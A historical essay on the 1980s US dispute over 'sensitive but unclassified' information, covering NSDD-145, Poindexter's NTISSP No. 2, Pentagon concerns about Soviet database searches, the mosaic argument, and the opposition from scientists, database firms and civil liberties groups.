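# The 1980s dispute over "sensitive but unclassified" information in the United States

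## The line between classified and open information in the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1987 the Reagan administration tried to protect "sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) information, which was not classified but which the government said could do harm if disclosed, lost or misused. Scientists, librarians, database companies and members of Congress opposed the effort because they feared that protecting such information would lead to restricting it. President Ronald Reagan began the effort in September 1984 with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. In October 1986 his national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under the directive, NTISSP No. 2, that defined SBU for the whole executive branch. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew that policy in March 1987, and the following winter the Computer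 Security Act gave civilian agencies the lead.

The dispute left unresolved whether a government can maintain a category between classified and open information without it gradually becoming like one or the other. People now ask the same question about some AI research. The answer depends partly on what counted as classified and open in the 1980s, and neither category was quite as simple as its name suggests.

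### How information became secret

Most government secrets were classified under an executive order, a presidential instruction that binds the executive branch. The order in force for most of the 1980s was Executive Order 12356, *National Security Information* (1982), which Reagan signed on 2 April 1982. An official could classify information only if it concerned one of ten subjects, including military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology, foreign relations and scientific matters relating to national security. The official also had to conclude that its unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause damage to the national security". Information was Confidential if the expected damage was below serious, Secret if it was serious, and Top Secret if it was exceptionally grave. Officials could use no other terms for classified information unless a statute provided otherwise.

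Only the President, agency heads and officials whom he named in the Federal Register, and people to whom they delegated the power in writing could make these findings. Someone who merely copied or summarized a classified document did not need this power and carried over the original markings. If a contractor or grantee of an agency without classifying power produced something that seemed to need secrecy, it had to protect the material and send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which had thirty days to decide whether to classify it. A person could read a classified document only if an agency had judged that person trustworthy (the clearance) and the reading was essential to a lawful government purpose (the "need to know").

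The order was broad. Officials could weigh the harm of a disclosure "in the context of other information", which already left some room for what is now called the mosaic argument, the claim that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. The tenth subject let agency heads add categories of their own, although the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy found in *Rethinking Classification* (1997) that they rarely did. The commission also noted that the successor order of 1995 was the first to require that classifiers be able to identify and describe the damage they feared.

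Reagan's order barred officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or to spare an agency embarrassment, and from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". Still, *An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (Schroeder, 1982), a guest article in a Justice Department bulletin, described the changes from the previous order as designed to strengthen the government's ability to protect national security information. This makes a further category harder to justify. Its proponents have to identify information that is dangerous enough to control but whose release would not meet a test as low as "damage", or explain why classification is the wrong tool for it.

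### What "unclassified" meant

"Unclassified" information was anything nobody had classified, from a press release to a tax return. A reader needed no clearance to see it but was not necessarily entitled to a copy.

That entitlement came from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. Anyone could request a record from a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency had to release it, even if its officials were uneasy about doing so, unless one of nine exemptions applied. The first exemption covered properly classified information. Others covered trade secrets, personal privacy, law enforcement files and the like, so agencies could also withhold some unclassified records, such as tax returns.

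A request made late in the dispute shows how Reagan's Executive Order 12356 worked with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In September 1990 Marc Rotenberg of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, asked for the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), the directive that had just replaced NSDD-145. In April 1992 the Council's staff sent him part of the text. They withheld the rest, and even the document's format, as classified under the order and therefore exempt under FOIA. The order also allowed a senior official to classify a document after someone had requested it under FOIA, provided the official did so personally and one document at a time.

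Congress had also set special rules for particular subjects, which Knezo (2003) collects in *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls*, a study for the Congressional Research Service. The patent commissioner could order an inventor to keep an invention secret, even one the government did not own. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons counted as secret from the moment of creation ("born classified"), with no decision by any official. Export law required a license to share certain unclassified technical data with foreigners. In 1984, then, some information between classified and open was subject to separate controls, each based on a statute and limited to a particular subject.

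Knezo found that no statute had ever defined SBU information, and that agencies using the label relied on definitions in other laws, including FOIA's exemptions. The label alone therefore gave an agency no legal ground for refusing a request, though officials might still act as if it did. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative arm, told a House subcommittee that without a definition of sensitive information, agencies could read the term broadly or narrowly, and that their reading would affect what they released to the public.

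### The databases

Much of the anxiety on both sides concerned the young online database industry. Dialog, built up by the aerospace company Lockheed under the engineer Roger Summit, let a customer with a terminal and a telephone line search large indexes of published literature. It opened for business in 1972, and the chronology published by Information Today lists its first offerings as a NASA index, *Nuclear Science Abstracts*, the education database ERIC and one called Pandex. Much of this was government work that the government had chosen to make public. Schrage (1986) reported in the *Washington Post* article *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* that by May 1986 Dialog had more than 250 databases and 80,000 customers, many of them overseas.

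NEXIS, run by Mead Data Central, did something similar for news, and its sister service LEXIS did so for law. Their users included corporations, newspapers, lawyers, doctors, accountants and government offices. The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), part of the Commerce Department, was the public outlet for technical reports written with federal money, which it sold to anyone who paid. NTIS also sold the congressional study most often consulted on this dispute, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), under order number PB88-143185.

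Nothing in these collections was classified, but the Pentagon worried about what readers could do with them by computer. Schrage described searches that retrieved in seconds what would otherwise take months to find in a library. Soviet scientists had said publicly that they used such services, by telephone from abroad, to keep up with Western technology. This was legal. In a 2000 interview with Ardito, Summit said that Dialog added masses of consistently formatted data and a precise search language, which together allowed a single query to run across many databases. Readers can use such a collection to answer questions that no single item in it answers.

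People disagreed about whether a collection of unclassified documents could need control when the documents themselves did not. Jack Simpson, the president of Mead Data Central, told a House hearing in February 1987 that no "magical transformation" takes place when someone types an unclassified document into a computer. Donald Weadon, a Washington export lawyer whom Schrage interviewed, thought that software that organized public material in certain ways might create information that deserved control. Simpson was plainly right about any single document, but his remark does not address Weadon's claim, which is about the output of a search. If Weadon was right, that is a reason to control searches, and labeling documents is a poor way to do so.

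### The institutions

The President and senior cabinet members settle defense and foreign policy in the National Security Council. The national security adviser runs its staff, which is why Poindexter's and Carlucci's names appear on the decisions of 1986 and 1987. The Defense Department led the work under NSDD-145, much of it through the National Security Agency (NSA), its agency for intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones.

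NSA's civilian counterpart was the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a Commerce Department laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Brooks Act of 1965 authorized it to set standards for the government's computers. In 1977, with technical help from NSA, it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a public method of scrambling data that banks came to rely on. The two agencies worked together more easily than the politics might suggest, but they had different customers. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that intelligence work puts confidentiality first, even at high cost, while civilian users often care most that nobody has altered their data. NSA also set some standards in secret, whereas business users were accustomed to open ones.

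The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held most of the hearings, through a subcommittee under Dan Glickman of Kansas. The Committee on Government Operations also had a claim to jurisdiction, and its leading voice on the subject was Jack Brooks of Texas, the author of the Brooks Act.

### Protecting a system and restricting a reader

Much of the argument went wrong because people used "protection" to mean two different things. System protection means securing the computers and lines that hold or carry information, so that no one can steal or tamper with it. Access restriction means deciding who may lawfully read the information. For example, if the Commerce Department puts a password on a computer so that an intruder cannot alter or delete a report on turbine alloys, it has protected a system, and anyone may still buy the report from NTIS. If the department tells NTIS to stop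 selling the report to foreigners, it has restricted access without making any computer more secure.

Almost nobody opposed securing government computers. In 1985, GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and judged all of them vulnerable to abuse, fraud and error. Restricting access to openly available information was far more controversial, and officials sometimes proposed both at once. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter, 1986) called for "system protection" but listed "disclosure" among the harms, a term that could cover both break-ins and open sales of information. It left agency heads to determine which information was sensitive. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee that wrote such policies, told Schrage that if dealing with the problem meant "putting a monitor on Nexis-type systems, then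 I'm for it." A reader of both the policy and Latham's remark could reasonably conclude that the policy was a first step toward such monitoring.

To keep out unauthorized readers, a computer manager needs a rule about who is authorized. A password only enforces existing law if that rule comes from FOIA and the other statutes, but if the official who stamps a document "sensitive" decides who may read it, the stamp becomes an access restriction. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology took the first approach in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), its report on the bill that became the Act. Under the committee's reading, designating information as sensitive was not a determination that the public could not have it.

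### What "stable" means here

Here, a middle category is any class of information that is neither classified nor freely open. It is stable if its scope, controls and legal basis stay roughly as its makers set them. It can fail in three ways. It can spread, as officials apply the label to more and more material without anyone having decided that they should. It can become a form of secrecy, so that readers need something close to a clearance. Or it can lapse, leaving the information open, because its makers withdraw it or its users stop paying attention to it. NTISSP No. 2 is an example of a lapse. It lasted four and a half months, too short a time to show much about whether the category would have spread.

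The first question is whether a category stayed stable, because supporters of a narrow category assumed that it would stay narrow and opponents assumed that it would grow. Stability does not show that a category is useful, since one could stay the same for decades while protecting nothing of value, and a useful one might need to grow.

### Timeline, 1982–1990

Accounts of the period often confuse the two main documents. In *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, a news story in *The Scientist*, Agres (1988) wrote that Carlucci had rescinded a "1984" memorandum, but the policy he rescinded dated from 1986. The 1984 document was NSDD-145, which remained in effect after the dispute.

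- **2 April 1982:** Reagan signs Executive Order 12356 on classification.
- **September 1982:** The Corson panel of the National Academies publishes *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), on controls over research.
- **17 September 1984:** Reagan signs NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).
- **27 June 1985:** Glickman introduces a first computer security bill, which later fails in the House.
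- **21 September 1985:** Reagan signs NSDD-189, which makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research.
- **29 October 1986:** Poindexter issues NTISSP No. 2 under the authority of NSDD-145.
- **6 January 1987:** Glickman introduces H.R. 145, the bill that becomes the Computer Security Act.
- **16 March 1987:** Carlucci rescinds NTISSP No. 2; NSDD-145 stays in force.
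- **June 1987:** The House passes H.R. 145.
- **8 January 1988:** The Computer Security Act becomes law and takes unclassified civilian systems out of NSDD-145's reach, without repealing the directive.
- **5 July 1990:** President George H. W. Bush signs National Security Directive 42, which rescinds NSDD-145 except for some continuing telecommunications work.

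## The administration's case and its two directives

The officials behind NSDD-145 and NTISSP No. 2 argued that the Soviet Union was designing weapons with the help of Western documents, most of them unclassified, and that computers were making those documents easier to find. If so, the United States would lose much of its technical lead even with a perfect classification system. On this view, the government needed a way to protect information that it had no grounds to classify.

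### What the Soviet Union was collecting

The evidence came mainly from two reports. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* reached Congress in the spring of 1982, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reprinted it that July in an information pack. The pack listed the remedies the administration had in mind, none of which involved databases: tighter export controls, more work against industrial espionage, a longer list of technologies too critical to export, and pressure on academics to reduce Soviet access to American research.

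The Pentagon's September 1985 update, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), has a separate passage on them. It also explains much more fully how the collecting worked. The Military Industrial Commission ran the main Soviet program. Design bureaus in twelve defense industries asked it for particular Western documents or equipment. The commission listed the requests, set aside money for them, and divided them among the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), the East European services and several civilian bodies, including the Academy of Sciences. Every year it compiled the ministries' accounts of what they had received and how many rubles this had saved them.

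In the early 1980s the list had more than 3,500 entries a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them. Each year they obtained about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved their industries about five years of development.

About 90 percent of the 100,000 documents were unclassified, and this figure mattered most to the dispute over unclassified information. Between 10 and 20 percent of those unclassified documents were under some corporate, export or government control, which left 72,000 to 81,000 documents a year unrestricted.

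Other figures in the report weaken the case. About 76 percent of the documents and hardware that the Soviets rated most significant were probably already classified, embargoed, export controlled or otherwise restricted. Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in acquiring about 90 percent of these items. Overt and academic collectors accounted for about 20 percent of all fully satisfied requests, but only about 5 percent of the most significant items. Open sources may have supplied more than that 5 percent, since the KGB and GRU also used public document clearinghouses. Still, most of the documents were open, while most of the items the Soviets valued most were already restricted, which suggests that enforcing the existing controls would have done more than adding a new one.

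Estimates of how much this saved the Soviet Union varied enormously. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* put the saving in military research "far in excess of $100 billion" and called the estimates behind that figure conservative. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 1.4 billion rubles saved in research projects from 1976 to 1980, or a little over $2 billion at the exchange rate it used elsewhere in its report. Its count left out capital costs, and it thought the Soviet figures were conservative, but these factors do not plausibly explain a more than fortyfold difference.

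### The quarrel over NTIS

The Commerce Department, which ran NTIS, was among those that wanted to restrict it. In January 1985 Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wrote to several cabinet colleagues that government agencies were "tolerating a massive give-away program", and proposed that the National Security Council lead an effort to keep the Soviet Union from getting sensitive technical information through NTIS. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied on 1 March that he supported this "wholeheartedly" and that his department would stop sending NTIS technical data subject to export controls (Department of Defense, 1985).

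In his letter, Weinberger also qualified Baldrige's warning, pointing out that only one of the Defense studies Baldrige had complained about finding at NTIS was dated after 1981. He asked that nobody relax the effort against illegal trade in technology. Baldrige estimated that this trade accounted for little more than 10 percent of what the Soviets acquired, but Weinberger called that share the "quality ten percent" because Soviet intelligence had deliberately targeted it.

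Weinberger could make his promise because Congress had already given him a power that other agencies lacked. In *Controlling Unclassified Scientific and Technical Information*, Blados (1987), an Air Force information manager writing in his own name, explained that before 1983 FOIA did not let the Pentagon refuse a request for unclassified technical data, even when the requester was a foreigner and exporting the data would have required a license. In effect, releasing such data to one member of the public released it to every foreign government.

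In September 1983 Congress authorized the secretary of defense to withhold technical data that had a military or space application and could not legally be exported without a license. This protected the Pentagon's own engineering data but did not cover NASA reports or commercial databases, which worried officials next.

### Searches from abroad and intercepted traffic

The Office of the Secretary of Defense said that an electronic database offered Soviet designers an "even more efficient means" of finding and ordering unclassified documents. The documents available through NTIS included studies of the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 fighter and the B-52 bomber. Nobody seriously disputed that Soviet researchers were searching such databases. Schrage reported that at a conference in Rome the head of the Soviet Union's National Center for Automated Data Exchange had described reaching American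 databases through networks in Canada, Europe and elsewhere.

The government did not know how much the Soviets gained from access to US databases. In an internal CIA memorandum, *Your Questions on the SWDR Describing Soviet Access to US Data Bases*, an official wrote that the agency was working with NSA to define the size of the problem "more accurately". The Commerce Department had assembled a group to oversee $400,000 for a possible study by the Rand Corporation, but the money disappeared and the group seemed to lose direction. A later Los Alamos project on the security of computerized databases stalled for lack of funds. The 1985 report's passage on databases has no estimate of how much online searching added to the older practice of ordering reports by mail.

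The administration had a stronger case on interception, which was a separate threat. In NSDD-145 the White House described telephone and computer networks as "highly susceptible to interception" by equipment that foreign nations already used extensively and that terrorists and criminals could also use. An agency that sends unclassified engineering data to a contractor over an ordinary telephone line has not decided to publish it, and no lawful reader loses access if the agency scrambles the signal. The same reasoning applies to careless storage. In August 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), Air Force auditors found more than 1,200 magnetic tapes holding "sensitive, unclassified" data available for purchase with surplus office furniture and supplies at three of the seven bases they checked. The auditors did not check whether anyone had bought one. Erasing a tape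 before selling it is a simple form of system protection and requires no ruling on who may read the contents.

### The mosaic argument

Protecting a database of published abstracts was harder to justify, because someone had already approved every item in it for public release, so officials relied on the mosaic argument. The White House put it strongly in 1984, writing that information "even if unclassified in isolation, often can reveal highly classified" matters when taken in aggregate. The Pentagon's 1985 report was more careful, saying that some of the abstracts in a database, taken together, "may reveal sensitive information" about American strategic capabilities.

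The idea had support outside the administration. In October 1986 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that large databases and good search tools made it relatively easy for a foreign agent to piece together something that deserved the label "top secret", according to *Making waves*, a news story in *Physics Today* (Goodwin, 1987).

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Some fact is properly secret.
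2. Several unclassified items each fail to reveal it.
3. A person who has all of them can work it out.
4. An adversary can collect them all, and a searchable database makes this cheap.
5. Controlling one or more of the items would keep the adversary from the secret, at an acceptable cost to everyone else.
6. Therefore the government should control some unclassified items.

An invented example shows where the argument is strong. Suppose an aircraft's maximum range is secret. A textbook formula gives the range of a jet in steady cruise as (V ÷ c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂), where V is the speed, c is the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights at the start and end of the cruise. A press release gives the speed as 900 kilometers an hour, the engine maker's brochure gives the fuel consumption as 0.8, a maintenance manual gives the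 weights as 20,000 and 14,000 kilograms, and a wind-tunnel report at NTIS gives the lift-to-drag ratio as 10. The range is then about 4,000 kilometers. No single document contained that number, so steps 2 and 3 hold, and anyone who searches under the aircraft's name may find all four documents in an afternoon.

Step 5 is the difficult one. Suppose the government withdraws the wind-tunnel report. An engineer looking at photographs of the wings might still guess that the ratio is between 8 and 12, which puts the range between about 3,200 and 4,800 kilometers. Withdrawing the report only makes the adversary's estimate less precise, and whether that helps depends on how precisely the adversary needs to know the range. Withdrawal achieves even less if NTIS has already sold copies.

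Even where step 5 holds, it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The official who withdraws the wind-tunnel report has to know which secret is at stake and which item gives it away. That official could classify the report instead, since Reagan's classification order already allowed for combinations of this kind. The argument therefore supports a separate label only for combinations that nobody can foresee. A defender could fairly reply that fast search systems make such combinations a real concern, because users may try thousands that no reviewer would think of. But if nobody has to name the secret, any item might be a piece of some mosaic, so this reasoning sets no limit on what the label could cover.

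The administration's best-documented example is the space shuttle. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, NASA documents and contractor studies were the Soviets' most important source of unclassified aerospace material from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. They covered the shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, and saved Soviet industries years of work on a very similar vehicle. But the documents were useful because each one contained good engineering, not because combining them revealed a hidden fact. The loss may have been just as serious, but it concerns what NASA should publish in the first place. The report discusses the shuttle immediately before its sentence about aggregation, so a reader could easily take it as proof of the mosaic argument.

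### What officials proposed to do about databases

The 1985 report suggested screening every candidate entry for a public database and either keeping sensitive government information out or restricting access to American and allied defense contractors. The report acknowledged that this might hold back American research.

Schrage wrote in May 1986 that an Air Force study, due the next month, would probably identify foreign access to databases as a significant defense concern. Conn (1986), in *Export Control and the IEEE*, a message to a computer mailing list, quoted an article about the Air Force's plan from *The Institute*, the newspaper of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The Air Force was considering limits on both government collections such as NTIS and private ones such as Dialog and Chemical Abstracts. It had proposed moving unclassified but "sensitive" items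 from the open databases to a special one that only American citizens could use. The IEEE objected, among other things, that this would put everything the Soviets wanted in a single place.

The same article attributed the study to "concern about technology transfer in general" rather than to specific incidents, and traced that concern to the Pentagon's 1985 report. The Air Force proposal therefore added no evidence about databases to the few paragraphs already in print.

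Other officials were looking at three further options, all of which Schrage described:

- **A label.** Donald Latham's interagency committee would recommend a category of data called "sensitive". Anyone who wanted such data from a database would need a special password or something similar.
- **An export license.** Foreigners would need the government's permission to search an American database, as they did to buy certain American machines.
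- **Monitoring.** A program inside the database would record who was asking for what. A search that combined "defense electronics" with "phased-array radar", for example, might set it off.

Stephen Bryen, the deputy undersecretary of defense for trade security policy, argued that the government should make access to databases "a licensable action". The Pentagon had recently decided to keep Soviet scientists off American supercomputers, on the theory that using one was equivalent to importing it. Bryen extended this theory to databases, arguing that a foreigner who searches one stored on a powerful computer is using that computer and so receives its computing power without an export license.

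The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a person with free use of a supercomputer can run a weapons simulation on it, whereas a Dialog customer could only look things up. The Pentagon objected to the information customers retrieved, much of which was available in print. Bryen admitted that existing law might not allow access to information to be licensed at all, and that global networks would make any such rule very hard to enforce, but he still thought it worth considering.

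### NSDD-145

By the time officials were discussing these options, the administrative structure for adopting one had existed for a year and a half. Reagan's NSDD-145 of September 1984 replaced most of PD-24, an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications, and set up that structure, which covered computers as well. NSDD-145 divides the work among four authorities.

| Body | Who held it | Main powers |
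|---|---|---|
| Systems Security Steering Group | The national security adviser (chair); the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense; the attorney general; the budget director; the director of central intelligence | Oversee the directive; review budgets; approve the civilian computer security standards that NBS issued; recommend ways to protect sensitive private information |
| National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee | An assistant secretary of defense (chair); members from 22 departments, services and agencies | Write operating policies and guidance for the whole government |
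| Executive Agent | The secretary of defense | Carry out the committee's policies; approve minimum security standards |
| National Manager | The director of NSA | Assess the weaknesses of government systems; approve all security standards, techniques and equipment; review agencies' security budgets |

Latham appears often in this dispute because he chaired the committee. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology counted twelve defense and intelligence agencies and ten civilian agencies among the members of Latham's committee. The NSA's director was also the steering group's executive secretary, and NSA staff ran the secretariat of Latham's committee.

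Latham told the House in February 1987 that critics had the structure wrong, because cabinet-level civilians sat "at the very top" of it. The department heads were cabinet-level civilians, but the national security adviser chaired the steering group, and Poindexter, a vice admiral, held that post when the group approved NTISSP No. 2.

The National Manager had to obey existing law, and he could not monitor an agency's communications without telling its head or examine its facilities without the head's approval. But he could approve or reject security standards for civilian computers that held no classified information. The Brooks Act had already given the Commerce Department responsibility for government computer standards, and this overlap became the central issue in the later fight over the Computer Security Act.

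Reagan set different rules for three kinds of information. Agencies had to use whatever means were necessary to protect systems that held classified information. They also had to protect "sensitive, but unclassified, government or government-derived information" whose loss could harm the national security interest, in proportion to the threat and the potential damage. For private information, the government would encourage and advise companies to protect their own sensitive systems, assist them "where appropriate", and ask for their views.

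On paper, then, no company had to do anything, but the phrase "government-derived" left room for doubt. Dialog, for example, had offered an index of NASA reports from the beginning. The index was private property made from government information, and a literal reading of the directive put it under the same mandatory rule as the government's own files. A database company could worry about this even if nobody in the White House intended it. Reagan also asked the steering group to identify categories of sensitive private information and to "recommend steps" for protecting them, without limiting what the steps might be.

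Officials defended the directive mainly on grounds of competence. Latham testified in June 1985, alongside two NSA officials, that agencies were not coordinating their security and that NSA had the experience to run it. He mentioned controlling access to unclassified networks so that hackers could not "just play havoc with our data". He also said the department was looking at "more rigorous ways of clearing people" who had access to computer systems, which would have sounded much more like secrecy to a librarian.

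### NTISSP No. 2

Reagan used the phrase "sensitive, but unclassified" in NSDD-145 without saying what made information sensitive, beyond possible harm to national security. Poindexter defined the term on 29 October 1986 in a short policy that he sent to cabinet members and agency heads for "immediate implementation".

Both directives defined sensitive information by the interests that could be harmed, but Poindexter's 1986 definition covered many more of them. The 1984 directive applied to information whose loss "could adversely affect the national security interest". Poindexter's applied if the harm was to national security "or other Federal Government interests", and it covered harm from disclosure, misuse or tampering as well as from loss. He described those other interests as "related, but not limited to" a wide range of economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological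 and law enforcement information, along with personal and proprietary information that citizens had given the government.

The new wording also departed from the Pentagon's existing usage. According to Goodwin, defense officials had for some time used "sensitive" for unclassified information under their control that was subject to export restrictions. They could check a document against the export regulations to see whether it qualified. No comparable list existed for "other Federal Government interests", and the definition was "not limited to" the examples Poindexter gave. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, later told Congress that he could not think of any data worth spending money on that fell outside the definition.

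The broad definition makes sense if the aim is to keep intruders out of government computers, because tax files and payrolls deserve protection just as missile studies do. Poindexter wrote that the policy complemented two existing budget office circulars on managing government information. As a rule for computer security, a broad definition costs money and does little other harm. It becomes dangerous if officials take "disclosure" to include lawful publication and use the definition to decide what the public should not see.

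The policy applied to every department and agency in the executive branch and to "entities, including their contractors," that handled SBU information electronically. Agency heads were to decide which of their information qualified by considering their responsibilities and experience, statutory requirements, and guidance from the National Manager on subjects that adversaries had targeted. NSA would help them assess threats on request.

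The director of central intelligence could also identify SBU information that bore on intelligence sources and methods, and set the rules for handling it. This was the only field in which an outside official could decide for every agency. The released text (one page remains withheld) sets no time limit on the label and includes no procedure for removing it and no way for the public to challenge it.

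The government also did not announce the policy. Goodwin reported that it never appeared in the Federal Register, and that the public first heard of it from Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon information official who worked for Latham. On 11 November 1986 she told a convention of database companies in New York that the question was not whether the government would protect information. "The question is, where will the controls be applied?" she said.

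### Three ordinary items

The definition is easier to judge when one applies it to things that nobody would think of as secret.

A crop forecast that the Department of Agriculture is about to publish is SBU, because a trader who saw it a day early could make a fortune at other people's expense, and its disclosure could therefore harm the government's agricultural and economic interests. This seems right, and a locked computer is the proper response. After publication, disclosure can do no more damage, but an intruder could still change the numbers in the department's files. Since the list of harms also includes "alteration", the published forecast remains SBU. The label is harmless as an instruction to guard the file, but it is absurd to describe a published forecast as sensitive. Under the 1984 wording, the forecast would have qualified only if somebody could connect it to national security.

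An abstract at NTIS, say of a report on turbine alloys, is a harder case. It contains technological information from the government, so it falls within the interests that Poindexter listed. Whether disclosing it could harm those interests depends on the mosaic argument. An official who rejects the argument will see no harm in one paragraph about alloys, while one who accepts it will find that this abstract counts as sensitive, as does nearly every other abstract in the collection with a conceivable military use. The NSA guidance would have favored the broader reading, because it was to cover subjects that adversaries had targeted, and the Pentagon had already reported that the Soviets were targeting NTIS. Once the department labeled the abstract, it would have had to protect it against the harm that disclosure could cause, even though NTIS existed to disclose it. The department could treat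 the instruction as meaningless or stop selling the abstract to some customers, and only restricting sales would have made any difference to the Soviet Union.

Poindexter's definition explicitly included "commercial proprietary information", so it covered a contractor's price list if the company gave it to the government in confidence. Companies were unlikely to object, since they wanted their prices kept from competitors and FOIA already had an exemption for confidential business information. But the policy also bound contractors that stored SBU information electronically, so a literal reader could conclude that the company now had a federal duty to protect its own price list on its own computer. If the same prices were in a printed catalog, they would not be proprietary and the duty would presumably not apply.

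### The replies from Latham and Odom

Latham responded to the alarm by denying that "sensitive" was a new classification. He told Goodwin that the word meant only that the information needed some sort of protection, and that the government had "carefully thought through" the policy with lawyers. Francis Sobieszczyk, head of the Pentagon's scientific and technical information section, added that the policy affected only the department's own databases and communications links.

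Latham was right in a legal sense. The released text contains no penalties, and the label alone was not grounds for refusing a FOIA request. But his colleagues had made it hard to believe that this was all they wanted. Bryen had told Schrage in May that "the practical option is to consider classification of the data base". Latham's own committee was then expected to propose a special password for the new category, and his remark about monitoring Nexis was already in print. Sobieszczyk's assurance covered less than the policy did, since Poindexter had addressed the policy to every executive branch agency and its contractors.

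Lieutenant General William Odom, the director of NSA, gave a more substantial reply. In February 1986, eight months before Poindexter's policy, he wrote to the chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the steering group had already settled that each department or agency "must make its own determination" of what was sensitive to its mission. Poindexter kept this rule, except for the special power over intelligence sources and methods. Odom also defended NSA's role on practical grounds. He testified in 1987 that a bill giving the standards work to NBS would "build a duplication", with one program to secure the computers of civilian agencies and another for those of the Defense Department.

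Odom's letter deals well with the fear that NSA would go through civilian files deciding what the public could read, but much less well with the fear that the category would grow. The definition had no outer limit, so an agency head could mark every file and still comply with the policy. Twenty or more agency heads could each apply it differently, and the steering group had reserved no power to tell any of them that they had gone too far.

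## The case for only two categories, classified or open

The simplest response to a definition of "sensitive" information with no outer limit was to drop the definition. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed this on 26 February 1987 to the House subcommittees considering Glickman's bill. "If it's classified, protect it," he said, adding that trade secrets and proprietary information already had statutes of their own. He thought officials should be able to withhold an unclassified document only under a law that Congress had passed for that kind of document, not merely because they considered it sensitive.

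Engineers, librarians and database companies roughly agreed in 1986 and 1987 that information should be either classified or open, but for different reasons, which do not all support the same amount of secrecy. An engineer who thinks open exchange strengthens the country wants officials to classify very little, while a librarian who objects to screening readers can accept a good deal of classification if the government does the screening.

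### Scientists and engineers

The scientists' quarrel with the government began before the concern about databases. In February 1980, under President Carter, the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that its meeting on a type of computer memory was subject to export licensing because foreigners were expected to attend. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. In August 1982, four days before a meeting of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE), the Pentagon learned that four Soviet scientists planned to attend. It confiscated papers from its own employees and warned the organizers that others were sensitive, and about 100 papers were dropped from the program. The Pentagon later cleared many of them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Science, Technology, and the First Amendment* (1988),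 though some turned out to involve classified research. An SPIE official thought that the government had overreacted and that the society's own members had probably panicked.

The 1982 meeting is the best evidence for scientists' frequent claim that people who face an unclear rule hold back more than it requires. A society administrator told the Office of Technology Assessment that there was an "extraordinarily chilling effect" because scientists who depended on Pentagon money did not want to annoy the Pentagon. A science policy specialist the office also interviewed thought the Pentagon had been far less strict in practice than on paper. Both accounts could be true, since authors who withdraw a paper in advance never find out how strict the Pentagon would have been.

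On 17 September 1985 the presidents of twelve scientific and engineering societies wrote to the secretary of defense that they would not sponsor closed or restricted sessions. They argued that researchers need open exchange to check one another's findings and avoid repeating work, and that secrecy harmed American science and industry more than it helped security. However, members still organized closed meetings alongside the open ones, which one society official called "a bit of a fiddle".

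The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) applied the same reasoning to databases. In May 1986 Benjamin Leon, who chaired its committee on technology transfer, wrote to the Air Force about the plan to move "sensitive" items into a special database for American citizens. In the passages that Conn copied from the institute's newspaper, Leon predicted that engineers in allied countries would find it easier to redo the work than to apply for access, while the Soviet bloc would spend whatever it took to get into a single collection of everything valuable, and would do so "with certain success".

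"Certain" was a guess. Although archives of classified documents also gather valuable material in one place, they admit only cleared people with a need to know, while the Air Force proposed to admit any American citizen. A Soviet agent would have needed only one American with a password to reach material the Air Force had already sorted. The Pentagon's own figures suggest that a light restriction would not have stopped the Soviets for long, since most of the items they valued most were probably under some control already. Leon's point about allies is harder to weigh because it depends on how much trouble an application would have been, and the Air Force had not yet designed one.

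John Richardson testified for the IEEE on the same day as Berman. He called the "unabridged dissemination" of unclassified scientific and technical information crucial to American industry, and warned that private as well as government information might qualify as sensitive. He supported Glickman's bill as an alternative to the Poindexter policy but, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, thought its definition of "sensitive" was also too broad.

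The case rested on an empirical claim that limits on unclassified information hurt the United States more than its adversaries, as Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) summarized it. Nobody had measured either harm. The strongest support came from the Corson panel of 1982, which found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed only a little to the flow of American technology to the Soviet Union.

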